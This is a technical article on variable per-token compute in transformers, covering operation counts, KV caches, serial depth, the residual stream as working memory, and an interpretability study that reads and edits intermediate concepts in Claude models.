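# Variable compute per token in transformers: early exit, adaptive depth and the residual stream as working memory

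## What a transformer spends on each token

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the standard design, every token passes through every layer of the network, so the model uses as much computation to predict a token that the context makes almost certain as to predict one that depends on a calculation.

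Researchers have built many designs that let the amount of compute vary from token to token. Some stop processing a token before the last layer or skip certain layers for it. Others repeat a group of layers until a halting rule ends the loop, or have the model produce extra tokens before its answer. Much of the interest in these designs comes from the fact that many predictions seem to settle partway through the layers, which suggests that much of the remaining computation could be skipped. Whether this inference holds depends on what the remaining layers do and how much a system saves by skipping them. Both questions require an exact account of what a standard transformer computes for each token.

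### From a token to a prediction

The transformers behind chat assistants are mostly decoder-only models, in which each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the forward pass (one run of the network) by following the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each position. The vector starts as a row of the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. For example, OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, according to the list of open models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

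Each layer updates the vector in two steps, starting with attention. The attention step multiplies the vector by learned matrices to form a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query with the key at each position up to and including its own, and divides each result by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. The layer multiplies the weighted sum of the values by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. In OLMo 2 7B, 32 attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices.

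The feed-forward step processes each position separately. In OLMo 2 7B, it expands the vector from 4,096 to 11,008 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, reduces the result to 4,096 numbers and again adds it to the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. These steps are the same however difficult the prediction is.

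### The prompt, the answer and the KV cache

Each layer of a transformer can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, because they all exist from the start. This phase is called prefill. In the next phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token per forward pass, because each pass needs the token that the previous pass produced.

During decode the keys and values of earlier positions stay the same, since no position draws on anything after it. Systems therefore store them in a KV cache. A new token computes its own query, key and value in each layer, reads the stored keys and values of that layer, and adds one entry per layer for later tokens to use. In their survey of such caches, Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size in bytes as

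2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads, D the length of each head's vectors, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The 2 covers keys and values. At two bytes per number, OLMo 2 7B needs 512 KiB for every token, or 2 GiB for a text of 4,096 tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model in the style of Llama 3.1 needs less per token, about 320 KiB, because it has only 8 key-value heads against OLMo's 32. With a context of 128,000 tokens it still fills roughly 40 GiB.

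Skipping layers leaves gaps in the cache. At layer 20, a new token attends to the entries that layer 20 computed for every earlier token. If an earlier token stopped at layer 12, its layer-20 entries do not exist.

### Counting the operations

Matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the arithmetic. Each weight in a matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the usual estimate of two floating-point operations per active parameter per token. "Active" means that the weight takes part in the forward pass for that token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the cost of a forward pass at about

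2N + 2 × (layers) × (context length) × (vector length)

operations per token, where N leaves out the embeddings. The second term is the cost of comparing the token with the tokens before it.

For OLMo 2 7B the published dimensions reproduce the total of 7.3 billion parameters, given that its feed-forward step uses three matrices where the textbook version has two. They also show where the work goes:

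| Part | Parameters | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table (one row looked up) | 0.41 billion | almost none |
| Attention matrices, 32 layers | 2.15 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Feed-forward matrices, 32 layers | 4.33 billion | 8.7 billion |
| Output matrix | 0.41 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Total | 7.30 billion | 13.8 billion |

A 7-billion-parameter model performs about 14 billion operations per token, not counting the comparison with earlier tokens. This count is the same whether the next token is an obvious "the" or the last digit of a sum.

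The comparison term grows with position. As the appendix to *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generation model, counts it, attention involves two matrix products, queries with keys and weights with values. A token that attends to S positions then costs 4 × S × 4,096 operations in each of OLMo's 32 layers. At the 100th position that comes to about 50 million operations, well under 1% of the total. At the 4,096th position it comes to 2.1 billion. A model of the same shape would spend as much on attention as on all its weights at around the 26,000th token. (Averaged over a whole text these figures halve, because early tokens have little to attend to, and this gives a term of the size that Kaplan and colleagues use.)

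### Work, serial depth and elapsed time

Serial depth is the number of steps that must run one after another between a computation's input and output. An operation count measures total work but doesn't show how much of it must happen in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a definition from the theory of circuits. They break a computation into elementary steps with at most two inputs each, then count the steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the previous one. Adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of only two, because the first two additions can run in parallel. Their example network, with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, performs 47 operations and has a depth of 9.

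Because wide sums collapse in this way, depth follows the number of layers far more than the number of weights. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds of 4,490 steps at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion: some 27 times the weights for 2.6 times the depth. With a slightly different elementary step, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, arrive at a rough formula for standard transformers,

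depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with L layers, vectors of length d, a context of S tokens and each logarithm rounded up. OLMo 2 7B at 4,096 tokens comes out at 32 × 77, or 2,464 steps. Doubling the context adds only 32.

Processing a prompt of 1,000 tokens and generating an answer of 1,000 tokens each take about 14 trillion operations, plus attention, but they differ in depth. The model processes the prompt in one forward pass, which is about 2,400 steps deep. It generates the answer in 1,000 consecutive passes, or about 2.4 million steps.

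Elapsed time also differs, and it depends on memory as much as on depth. For each token of the answer, the processor fetches nearly all the weights, about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. GPU memory delivers between 1 and 5 terabytes a second, so the fetching alone takes roughly 3 to 14 milliseconds per token, or 3 to 14 seconds for the whole answer. Prefill can use each fetched weight on many prompt tokens at once. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) therefore describes prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

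Operators reduce the number of weight fetches per token by batching, which means producing tokens for many users in the same pass so that one fetch serves all of them. If one token in the batch skips a layer that the others use, the processor does less arithmetic but still has to fetch that layer's weights.

### What counts as variable compute

Compute is variable when the work a system executes differs between tokens or inputs because of their content. One can test for this by keeping the model and its settings fixed and counting the operations the system runs for the token at the same position in two texts of equal length. Compute varies per token if the two counts can differ, and only per input if they always match but two prompts of equal length can lead to different total counts.

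Mixture-of-experts models use different weights for different tokens, but most don't vary the amount of compute. Such a model replaces the feed-forward step with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small trained layer, the router, picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them per token, so 3.4 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active and a token takes about 7 billion operations instead of 61 billion. Every token gets the same saving. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a fixed number of experts means equal expert work even where tokens differ in difficulty.

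Attention doesn't adapt compute to content either, because its cost depends on a token's position. The 4,000th token of a text costs more than the 100th, but changing what the text says without changing its length affects neither cost. Designers can limit this growth without making it depend on content. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the successor model, three of every four layers attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 32 layers and the same vector length for the 7-billion-parameter versions of both generations. At position 32,768, the window would therefore reduce the attention cost from about 17 billion operations to 6 billion, whatever the token.

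A looped model sends each token through the same group of layers more than once. Sheffield and colleagues calculate its depth by multiplying the depth of one iteration by the number of iterations, so 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 separate layers. Running the layers twice also doubles the computation, because each weight is used twice and the rule of two operations per parameter has to count each use. If the model always runs two iterations, every token gets both, so the test shows no difference between tokens.

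A reasoning model's compute varies per input but not per token. Before it answers, the model writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in text, and it tends to write more for harder questions. Each token of that text gets an ordinary forward pass, so harder questions take more compute only because they lead to more tokens. For a model of OLMo's size, 10 tokens take 140 billion operations and 2,000 tokens take 28 trillion. If a user sets a larger reasoning budget by hand, the change in compute comes from the settings rather than the content of the question.

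The word "executed" also excludes designs in which a controller scales what each layer adds to the residual stream, with a different coefficient for each token. The system has to run a layer before it can scale the result, so even a coefficient near zero doesn't skip the layer. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (Li, Shang and Luo, 2026) tested one such design, FeatureGate, on models with 24 layers and 76 million parameters. All 24 layers ran for every token, and the adaptive version was 30.8% slower than the same model without the controller, taking 25.31 milliseconds per batch against 19.36. The coefficients hardly depended on content. With the model frozen and its coefficients replaced by one fixed number per layer, it kept 98.7% of its advantage over a version with a single coefficient throughout.

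They ran the same check on MUDDPythia, a public model with 1.4 billion parameters that mixes the outputs of earlier layers in proportions computed for each token. Swapping those proportions between texts raised its average prediction loss from 2.87 to 4.77, so the model's output clearly depends on how the proportions vary with content. But MUDDPythia also runs every layer, so varying them saves no operations.

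Li, Shang and Luo conclude from this that methods claiming to stop early or skip layers must report executed depth, operations, latency or throughput as well as accuracy. In their own comparison, a model that always runs 15 layers had 36.7% lower latency but lost some accuracy. Although its compute is fixed, this model is a fair baseline, because choosing depth for each token is only useful if it works better than a plain, shallower model at the same speed.

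Even a count of skipped operations can overstate the time saved. Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, trained a per-token gate on the layers of a small character-level model and reported a saving of 22.8% in "token-layer operations", with validation loss up by 0.4%. That figure was calculated by adding up gate values. Every layer still ran in the version used for training, and a pass took about 1% longer than in the ungated model. A second version skipped the feed-forward step wherever the gate value passed one half, but still ran attention in full. It cut the time per pass from 113.2 to 110.7 milliseconds, a speedup of 2.3%, but only with at least 64 texts in the batch. A gate setting that counted as a 13.9% saving gave no speedup. These models had around 5 million parameters and ran on a laptop chip, so the percentages may not apply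 to large models.

What can vary, then, follows from the way the total adds up. The work behind an answer is a sum over the positions that the model processes, the layers it runs at each position, the iterations of those layers and the experts inside them, at two operations per weight, plus attention. Content can enter at any of these four places:

- **Layers run.** A token stops before the last layer, or goes around some layers on the way. Both its work and its serial depth fall.
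- **Experts run.** LongCat-Flash, a large mixture-of-experts model, adds "zero-computation" experts to the router's choices, which return their input unchanged. A token that draws several of them does less work. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), tokens used about 8 real experts on average during training, with a standard deviation that grew to 3. Experts run side by side, so serial depth hardly changes.
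- **Iterations run.** A looped model applies its shared layers more often to some tokens than to others, under a halting rule. Work and depth rise together.
- **Positions processed.** The model handles more tokens before it answers, as with a chain of thought. Each one costs a further forward pass and adds an entry to the KV cache in every layer.

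## The residual stream as a memory that layers read and write

When a token skips a layer, that layer adds nothing to the token's residual stream, so every later layer works from a different vector. How much this changes the prediction depends on what the later layers would have done with the missing output. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside trained networks, usually approaches this question using the framework in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper treats the stream as a shared space through which all the layers communicate. It works out the details on models with at most two layers and no feed-forward steps, so the evidence on larger models comes from later work.

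### Reading, writing and virtual weights

Because each attention head and each feed-forward step (a "component", for short) adds its output to the stream, the vector at one position after L layers is

x_L = x_0 + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (a_L + f_L)

where x_0 is the token's embedding, a₁ is the summed output of the attention heads in layer 1, and f₁ is the output of its feed-forward step. The stream does no processing of its own, and every term enters the sum with the same weight.

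A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix. Each row of the matrix defines a direction, and each entry of the product measures how far the stream extends along that direction (its projection). The component writes by multiplying its internal results by a second matrix and adding the product to the stream. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's predictions. The vector's individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything, and an item of information corresponds to a direction.

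Suppose that an early component has computed some values h and writes W_O h to the stream, and that a later component reads the stream through the matrix W_I. The later component gets

W_I x = W_I W_O h + W_I × (everything else in the stream)

The product W_I W_O depends only on the trained weights. Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights because they act like a matrix connecting the two components directly, however many layers lie between them. If the product is zero, the later component can't read the earlier one's output directly, but it may still receive it indirectly if a layer in between reads that output and writes a result derived from it.

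Elhage and colleagues describe this structure as "deeply linear". John Hewitt objects to the phrase in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. If one adds a vector v to the stream at layer 10, layers 11 to 20 read an altered stream and process it through nonlinear functions. Their outputs change too, so the state at layer 20 is not the old state plus v. Virtual weights therefore capture only the direct effect of a write, not its effects through later layers. Similarly, skipping a layer removes its own term from the sum and may change every later term.

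### A worked example in four dimensions

Take an empty stream with four dimensions. One component writes 3u, where u = (1, 0, 0, 0), and another writes 2v, where v = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). Both directions have length 1. The stream now holds

(3, 0, 0, 0) + (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) = (4.2, 1.6, 0, 0)

A third component reads along u and gets 4.2. Of this, 3 comes from the item stored along u and 1.2 is interference from the item stored along v. The virtual weight between the component that wrote along v and this reader is the dot product of u and v, 0.6, so the value of 2 written along v contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

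To erase the first item, a component has to write −3u. This leaves (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), so a reader along u still gets 1.2 even though the item stored there is gone. The component also needs the original amount, 3, but reading along u gives 4.2. Writing −4.2u instead would damage the second item, because the stream would become (0, 1.6, 0, 0) and a reader along v would get 1.28 instead of 2.

The sum also doesn't show which component wrote what. If one component had written 4.2 along the first axis and another had written 1.6 along the second, the resulting vector would be the same. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) ranks the separate outputs of the components above the stream itself as a source of information, because the outputs determine the stream's state but can't be recovered from it.

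### More items than dimensions

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 dimensions in its residual stream. Each of its 12 feed-forward steps has 3,072 neurons (the numbers in the expanded middle of the step). That makes 36,864 neurons in total, or 48 for each dimension of the stream. OLMo 2 7B has 86 per dimension. Elhage and colleagues call the stream's limited space "bandwidth". They point out that halfway through a 50-layer model with the usual proportions, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and the same number have yet to read from it.

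A space with 768 dimensions can contain at most 768 directions that are all orthogonal (at right angles) to each other, but it can contain vastly more that are nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, or 0.04 for GPT-2 small, compared with 0.6 in the example above. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement by its usual name, superposition.

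Superposition causes interference between items. If k other items of equal strength are present in random directions, reading one item picks up noise of roughly √(k/d) times that strength, where d is the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, this factor is about 0.2 for 30 other items and 0.6 for 300. Superposition therefore works as long as only a few of the possible items are present at once. It is still a hypothesis about trained models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the field's core hypotheses.

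In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such interference in a one-layer model with 256 dimensions. They expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and output scores. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output scores raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. It probably exists because "IN" and thousands of other tokens have to share 256 dimensions. It does little harm because other contributions to the score almost always outweigh it.

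Most of the connections mattered very little. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.01 nats, compared with a loss of around 3.33 nats at the end of training. This does not save computation over the original model, because the expanded version has over 100 times as many weights. When Turner, Wu and Batson pruned it to roughly the original size, its performance suffered badly. The superfluous connections come from packing many functions into a small space, and skipping a layer or matrix would not remove them.

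### Components that erase

Because space in the residual stream is so scarce, we would expect some components to delete information that is no longer needed. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in the weights. Some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read from, and some attention heads attend mostly to their own position and write back the negative of what they read.

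Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, caught the process in action in a model with four layers and 512 dimensions. They tracked how much of a component's output b is still present in the stream a at later points, using the ratio

(a · b) / ‖b‖²

which is 1 if the output is fully there and 0 if it is gone. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12 after the attention step of the third. Six of the eight heads in that step wrote in the opposite direction. Together they removed 90.7% of the first head's output in the median case, and in the middle half of cases between 70% and 113%, so they sometimes overshot, like the careless eraser in the example.

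To test whether these six heads were responding to the content itself, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the values they read, leaving the stream otherwise intact. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. This is good causal evidence, but only for one head in one small model.

Erasure can also mislead anyone who reads the stream partway through the model. A common technique multiplies a component's output by the model's output matrix to estimate which tokens it makes more likely. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head appeared to raise "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same. The head always wrote something that happened to point towards "bottom", and later heads removed most of it before the prediction.

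### Growth, fading and normalisation

Most current models normalise the stream before each attention and feed-forward step. Apart from a learned rescaling and a constant factor, the step receives the vector divided by its length, while the stream keeps its full length. In the example, the vector (4.2, 1.6, 0, 0) has a length of about 4.5, so a reader along u gets 4.2 / 4.5, or 0.93. If another component then writes (0, 0, 10, 0), the length rises to about 11 and the same reader gets 0.38. The first item loses more than half its strength, although the new write adds nothing along its direction.

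Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the length of the residual stream vector in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Between layers 5 and 41 it grew by about 4.5% per layer, nearly fivefold in total. An output of the same length makes up a smaller share of a longer stream, so layer 41 has to write a vector nearly five times as long as layer 5's to have the same effect on what the next step reads.

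In GPT-2 XL, later layers write longer vectors. Heimersheim and Turner found that the attention and MLP outputs grew at about the same rate as the stream, though the attention outputs fell behind from around layer 30. The attention weights that determine the size of those outputs grew too. Ferrando and colleagues add that the matrices through which components read stay the same size across layers. Normalisation alone would make late writes count for less, but training has largely compensated for this, and the older content loses strength with depth instead. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that the first few layers and the final ones write much more, relative to the stream, than those in between. So one can't justify skipping the last layers by saying that their additions are small.

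The reason for the growth is less clear. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that fading is a substitute for erasing. A component reads 0.38 along u whether the stream holds 4.2 in a vector of length 11 or 42 in a vector of length 110, so the reading doesn't determine how much to subtract. Adding new content at a larger size is easier. This explanation fits the different, irregular growth curve at the first position of a text, which can attend only to itself and where the length of the stream is therefore predictable. But in some models from the research group EleutherAI, the length also decreases at ordinary positions. Heimersheim and Turner did not expect this from their explanation, and they call their account of the growth's purpose a guess.

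### How far the comparison with memory holds

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, call each residual stream "functionally analogous" to an addressable memory. For the analogy to be more than a figure of speech, what a component writes should persist, later components should be able to find and overwrite it, and the space should be limited.

The residual stream is a sum, so what a layer writes to it stays there unless another component adds its negative. Measurements also show this persistence. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found that the individual numbers in the stream change smoothly from layer to layer. The content can still become harder to read, because normalisation scales it down as the stream grows.

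Addressing works well for attention heads. A head in GPT-2 small reads only 64 of the 768 dimensions, so two heads can use separate parts of the stream without disturbing each other. Addressing barely applies to feed-forward steps, which have more neurons than the stream has dimensions. Hewitt's note points out that a matrix of that shape will normally respond to every direction in the stream. A layer also can't retrieve just what layer 5 wrote, because the sum has merged all the outputs. Attention Residuals, a recent design, makes this possible. As *Depth Memory* (2026) describes it, each layer takes a weighted average of the separate earlier outputs, with weights that depend on what those outputs contain.

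To overwrite information in the stream, as the erasing heads do, a component must add a vector with the right direction and size, whereas a computer just replaces the value at an address. The stream's capacity is also limited. It has no fixed number of slots, but each additional item makes all the others a little harder to read.

The comparison with computer memory is weakest on memory management. A computer program reserves an address, the system can stop other programs from writing to it, and the address is freed after use. In a transformer, nothing reserves or protects a direction in the residual stream, so any later component can write to it, and nothing routinely frees it after use. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) examines small two-layer models that sort sequences. In these models, the output of the first attention step stayed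 in the stream after the first feed-forward step had used it, even though its remaining direct contribution carried nothing the decision needed.

Each token also starts a new stream instead of inheriting the previous position's vector. Attention heads can read the streams of earlier positions but, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) points out, they write only to the current one. Information therefore passes between positions only through attention, which uses the stored keys and values, or through the token the model generates.

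Attention and the choice of token both pass limited information to later positions. Later positions can read what layer 20 writes only from layer 21 upwards, so most of the next token's layers cannot use a result that was computed late. Attention never carries the last layer's output to another position, so that output affects the rest of the text only through the choice of token. With OLMo's vocabulary of 100,352 entries, that choice conveys less than 17 bits, while the last layer's output vector takes up 65,536 bits at two bytes per number. If the stream is a working memory, the model restarts it from the embedding for every token, with only partial access to the streams of earlier tokens.

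### Memory, communication channel or iterative refinement

Elhage and colleagues prefer to call the stream a communication channel, and use "memory" only for its dimensions. Zhang and colleagues describe a shared memory state that the layers update iteratively, while in a figure in Millière and Buckner's paper, components "successively refine" the vector. These descriptions lead to different expectations about what happens when a model skips layers, even though they sound interchangeable.

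If the residual stream is a memory, a late layer may depend on information that an early layer stored, even if that information doesn't affect the decoded prediction in between. If the stream is a channel, the important thing is which components read which other components' outputs. Cutting a single connection should then change how the receiving component behaves, as it did when Janiak and colleagues hid one head's output from the six heads that erase it. Skipping a layer would deprive later components of whatever they needed from it, which could be nothing or something essential.

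Saving compute looks easier under the iterative refinement view, in which the stream holds an estimate of the next token and each layer improves it a little. An intermediate state would then be a rougher version of the final one, successive updates would mostly point in the same direction and get smaller, and stopping early would reduce accuracy only slightly.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each component's output and the residual stream at that point in Llama 3.1 70B, as a rough test of how the component changes the stream. They interpret a value near zero as a new feature, a negative value as erasing and a positive value as strengthening what is already there. Around the middle of the network, the outputs switched sharply from erasing to strengthening. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large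 Language Models?* (2025) uses the point where the average similarity turns positive as one estimate of how much of its depth a model effectively uses.

This suggests refinement in the upper half, at most. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that in some models, adjacent layers systematically write in opposing directions throughout the first two-thirds of the network, while other models show no such pattern. The large updates in the final layers don't fit ever smaller corrections either. Interpreting the cosines this way also assumes that features are orthogonal, which superposition rules out. In the four-dimensional example, the second write has a cosine of 0.6 with the 3u already in the stream, so the test would count it as strengthening, although it stores a new item.

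The difference matters most for information that other positions need. Suppose the decoded prediction for a token in a 32-layer model is already stable at layer 12. Layers 13 to 32 would probably change that prediction only by sharpening it, but they might also write information to the stream that later tokens would read through attention. The stable prediction at this position doesn't show whether they would.

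## What models hold in the residual stream, and designs that enlarge it

To find out whether a token's residual stream still holds something useful after the prediction has settled, researchers have to read the stream partway through the network, and preferably change it too. A readout decodes the stream to show that some content is present. A causal intervention alters that content to test whether the model's output changes accordingly. Interventions give stronger evidence, because a stream can contain information that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

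In cognitive science, working memory briefly holds a small amount of content for use by several mental processes, such as speech and reasoning. The residual stream holds content through a forward pass, but it is less clear whether this content includes intermediate results that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, whether several later computations use the same item, and how many items fit.

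### Reading the stream in the model's own vocabulary

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested all of this on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues studied only this kind of access and take no position on whether models have experiences.

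An older way to read the stream, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate stream by the model's output matrix as if it came from the last layer. This assumes that a direction means the same thing at every depth, and in early layers the results are mostly noise. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. It estimates how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t would move the last layer's stream, both at that position and at every later one. To a first approximation this effect is a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

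J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

readout = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, and W_U is the output matrix. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Averaging over many contexts picks out content the model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so.

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one vocabulary token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so any stream vector can be written as a weighted sum of these directions in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of vectors that are weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with nonnegative weights. A search procedure finds the J-space vector closest to the actual stream vector, and they treat the remainder as outside the J-space.

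The lens also allows precise edits. To exchange one concept for another, they compute

c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where the two columns of V are the directions for the two concepts, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, c contains the amount of each concept in the stream, and σ swaps the two amounts. If the stream contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edited stream contains 1 and 5. Everything at right angles to the two directions stays as it was.

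### Intermediate results within one forward pass

The answer to a two-hop question depends on another answer that is left unstated. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top prediction changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new intermediate answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They note that another group had already used the logit lens to decode and redirect the intermediate step of such questions.

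The swap might work only because the direction for "ant" also partly encodes "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer itself at different depths. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

They also tested whether the J-space has a special role or whether any direction associated with the concept would have the same effect. They built a vector for each intermediate without using the lens, by averaging the stream over prompts that imply it and subtracting the average over all intermediates. The J-space part of this vector accounted for only 10–15% of its variance, but swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainder and held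 the J-space amounts at their original values, the answer changed in 6%. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

Planned rhymes provide another kind of causal evidence, because the planned word lies several tokens ahead. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The readout already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping the planned word to "light" made the model end the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned ending therefore influenced the word before it. This is a single couplet, so it shows that such planning can happen but not how common it is.

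Opus 4.5 spread the steps of a calculation over its layers when it correctly answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position of the prompt, 21 first ranked top in the readout at about 71% of the network's depth, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues patched activations and found causal evidence for the same order. A model that skipped its last layers on this token would probably fail to reach 49.

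Models sometimes do unrelated computation at positions where the next token is easy to predict. Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. At one such position, in the middle of "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", then to "edly" in the final layers. The readout doesn't show that anything later used the seven.

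What the residual stream holds at one position can change a prediction many tokens later while leaving the predictions in between mostly unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. They then added the direction for one concept, such as "lightning", to the stream while the model processed the user's message. In most trials the model named the concept when it reached the relevant point of its answer, and the addition did not make the model name it any earlier.

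This content travels through attention, and a few heads carry much of it. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that copy J-space content most strongly and faithfully, the model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when they switched off randomly chosen heads. But the rate at which the model reported an implanted concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Anyone who used next-token agreement to measure the effect of skipping these heads would greatly underestimate it.

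### Which tasks depend on this content

Many tasks don't depend on what the J-space holds. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and swapped the language in the J-space for another. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model called a Spanish passage French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout both when the model answered questions about the language and when it continued the text, so the readout alone would have wrongly suggested that continuing the text depended on it.

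Counting characters works similarly. The model must track a line's length to wrap text at the right width, but no numbers appeared in the readout while it was continuing the text. They appeared when the model was asked for the count, and even more often when it was asked for the count's first letter. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answers to both questions but not its line breaks.

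A broader test removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions dropped almost to zero. Scores on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and extracting answers from text hardly changed. Summaries, translations and sonnets became clearly worse than those of the smaller, unaltered Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, the altered model did much better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the written steps hold information the residual stream would otherwise have to hold.

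Claude without the J-space could still pass multiple-choice exams and pick the odd one out of a list, so Anthropic overstates the result when it writes in its plain-language summary that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The results support part of the case for variable compute, because most tokens of ordinary text seem to need little of the J-space's content, while a few depend on it heavily. They don't show that a system could save compute on the easy tokens, because every layer still ran during these tests and only one small part of the residual stream was missing.

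### How many items fit

In the first third of the network, readouts from the J-space were mostly meaningless. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they showed concepts that tended to persist from one token to the next, and after that they showed the upcoming output. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the early layers hold no such content or hold it in a form the lens can't read.

In the middle band, about 25 directions were active at a typical position, where a direction counts as active if it improves the reconstruction of the stream more than a random direction would. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. Much of the rest is low-level information such as syntax. The J-space shares its dimensions with this other content, so a designer couldn't isolate it by keeping some dimensions and discarding the others.

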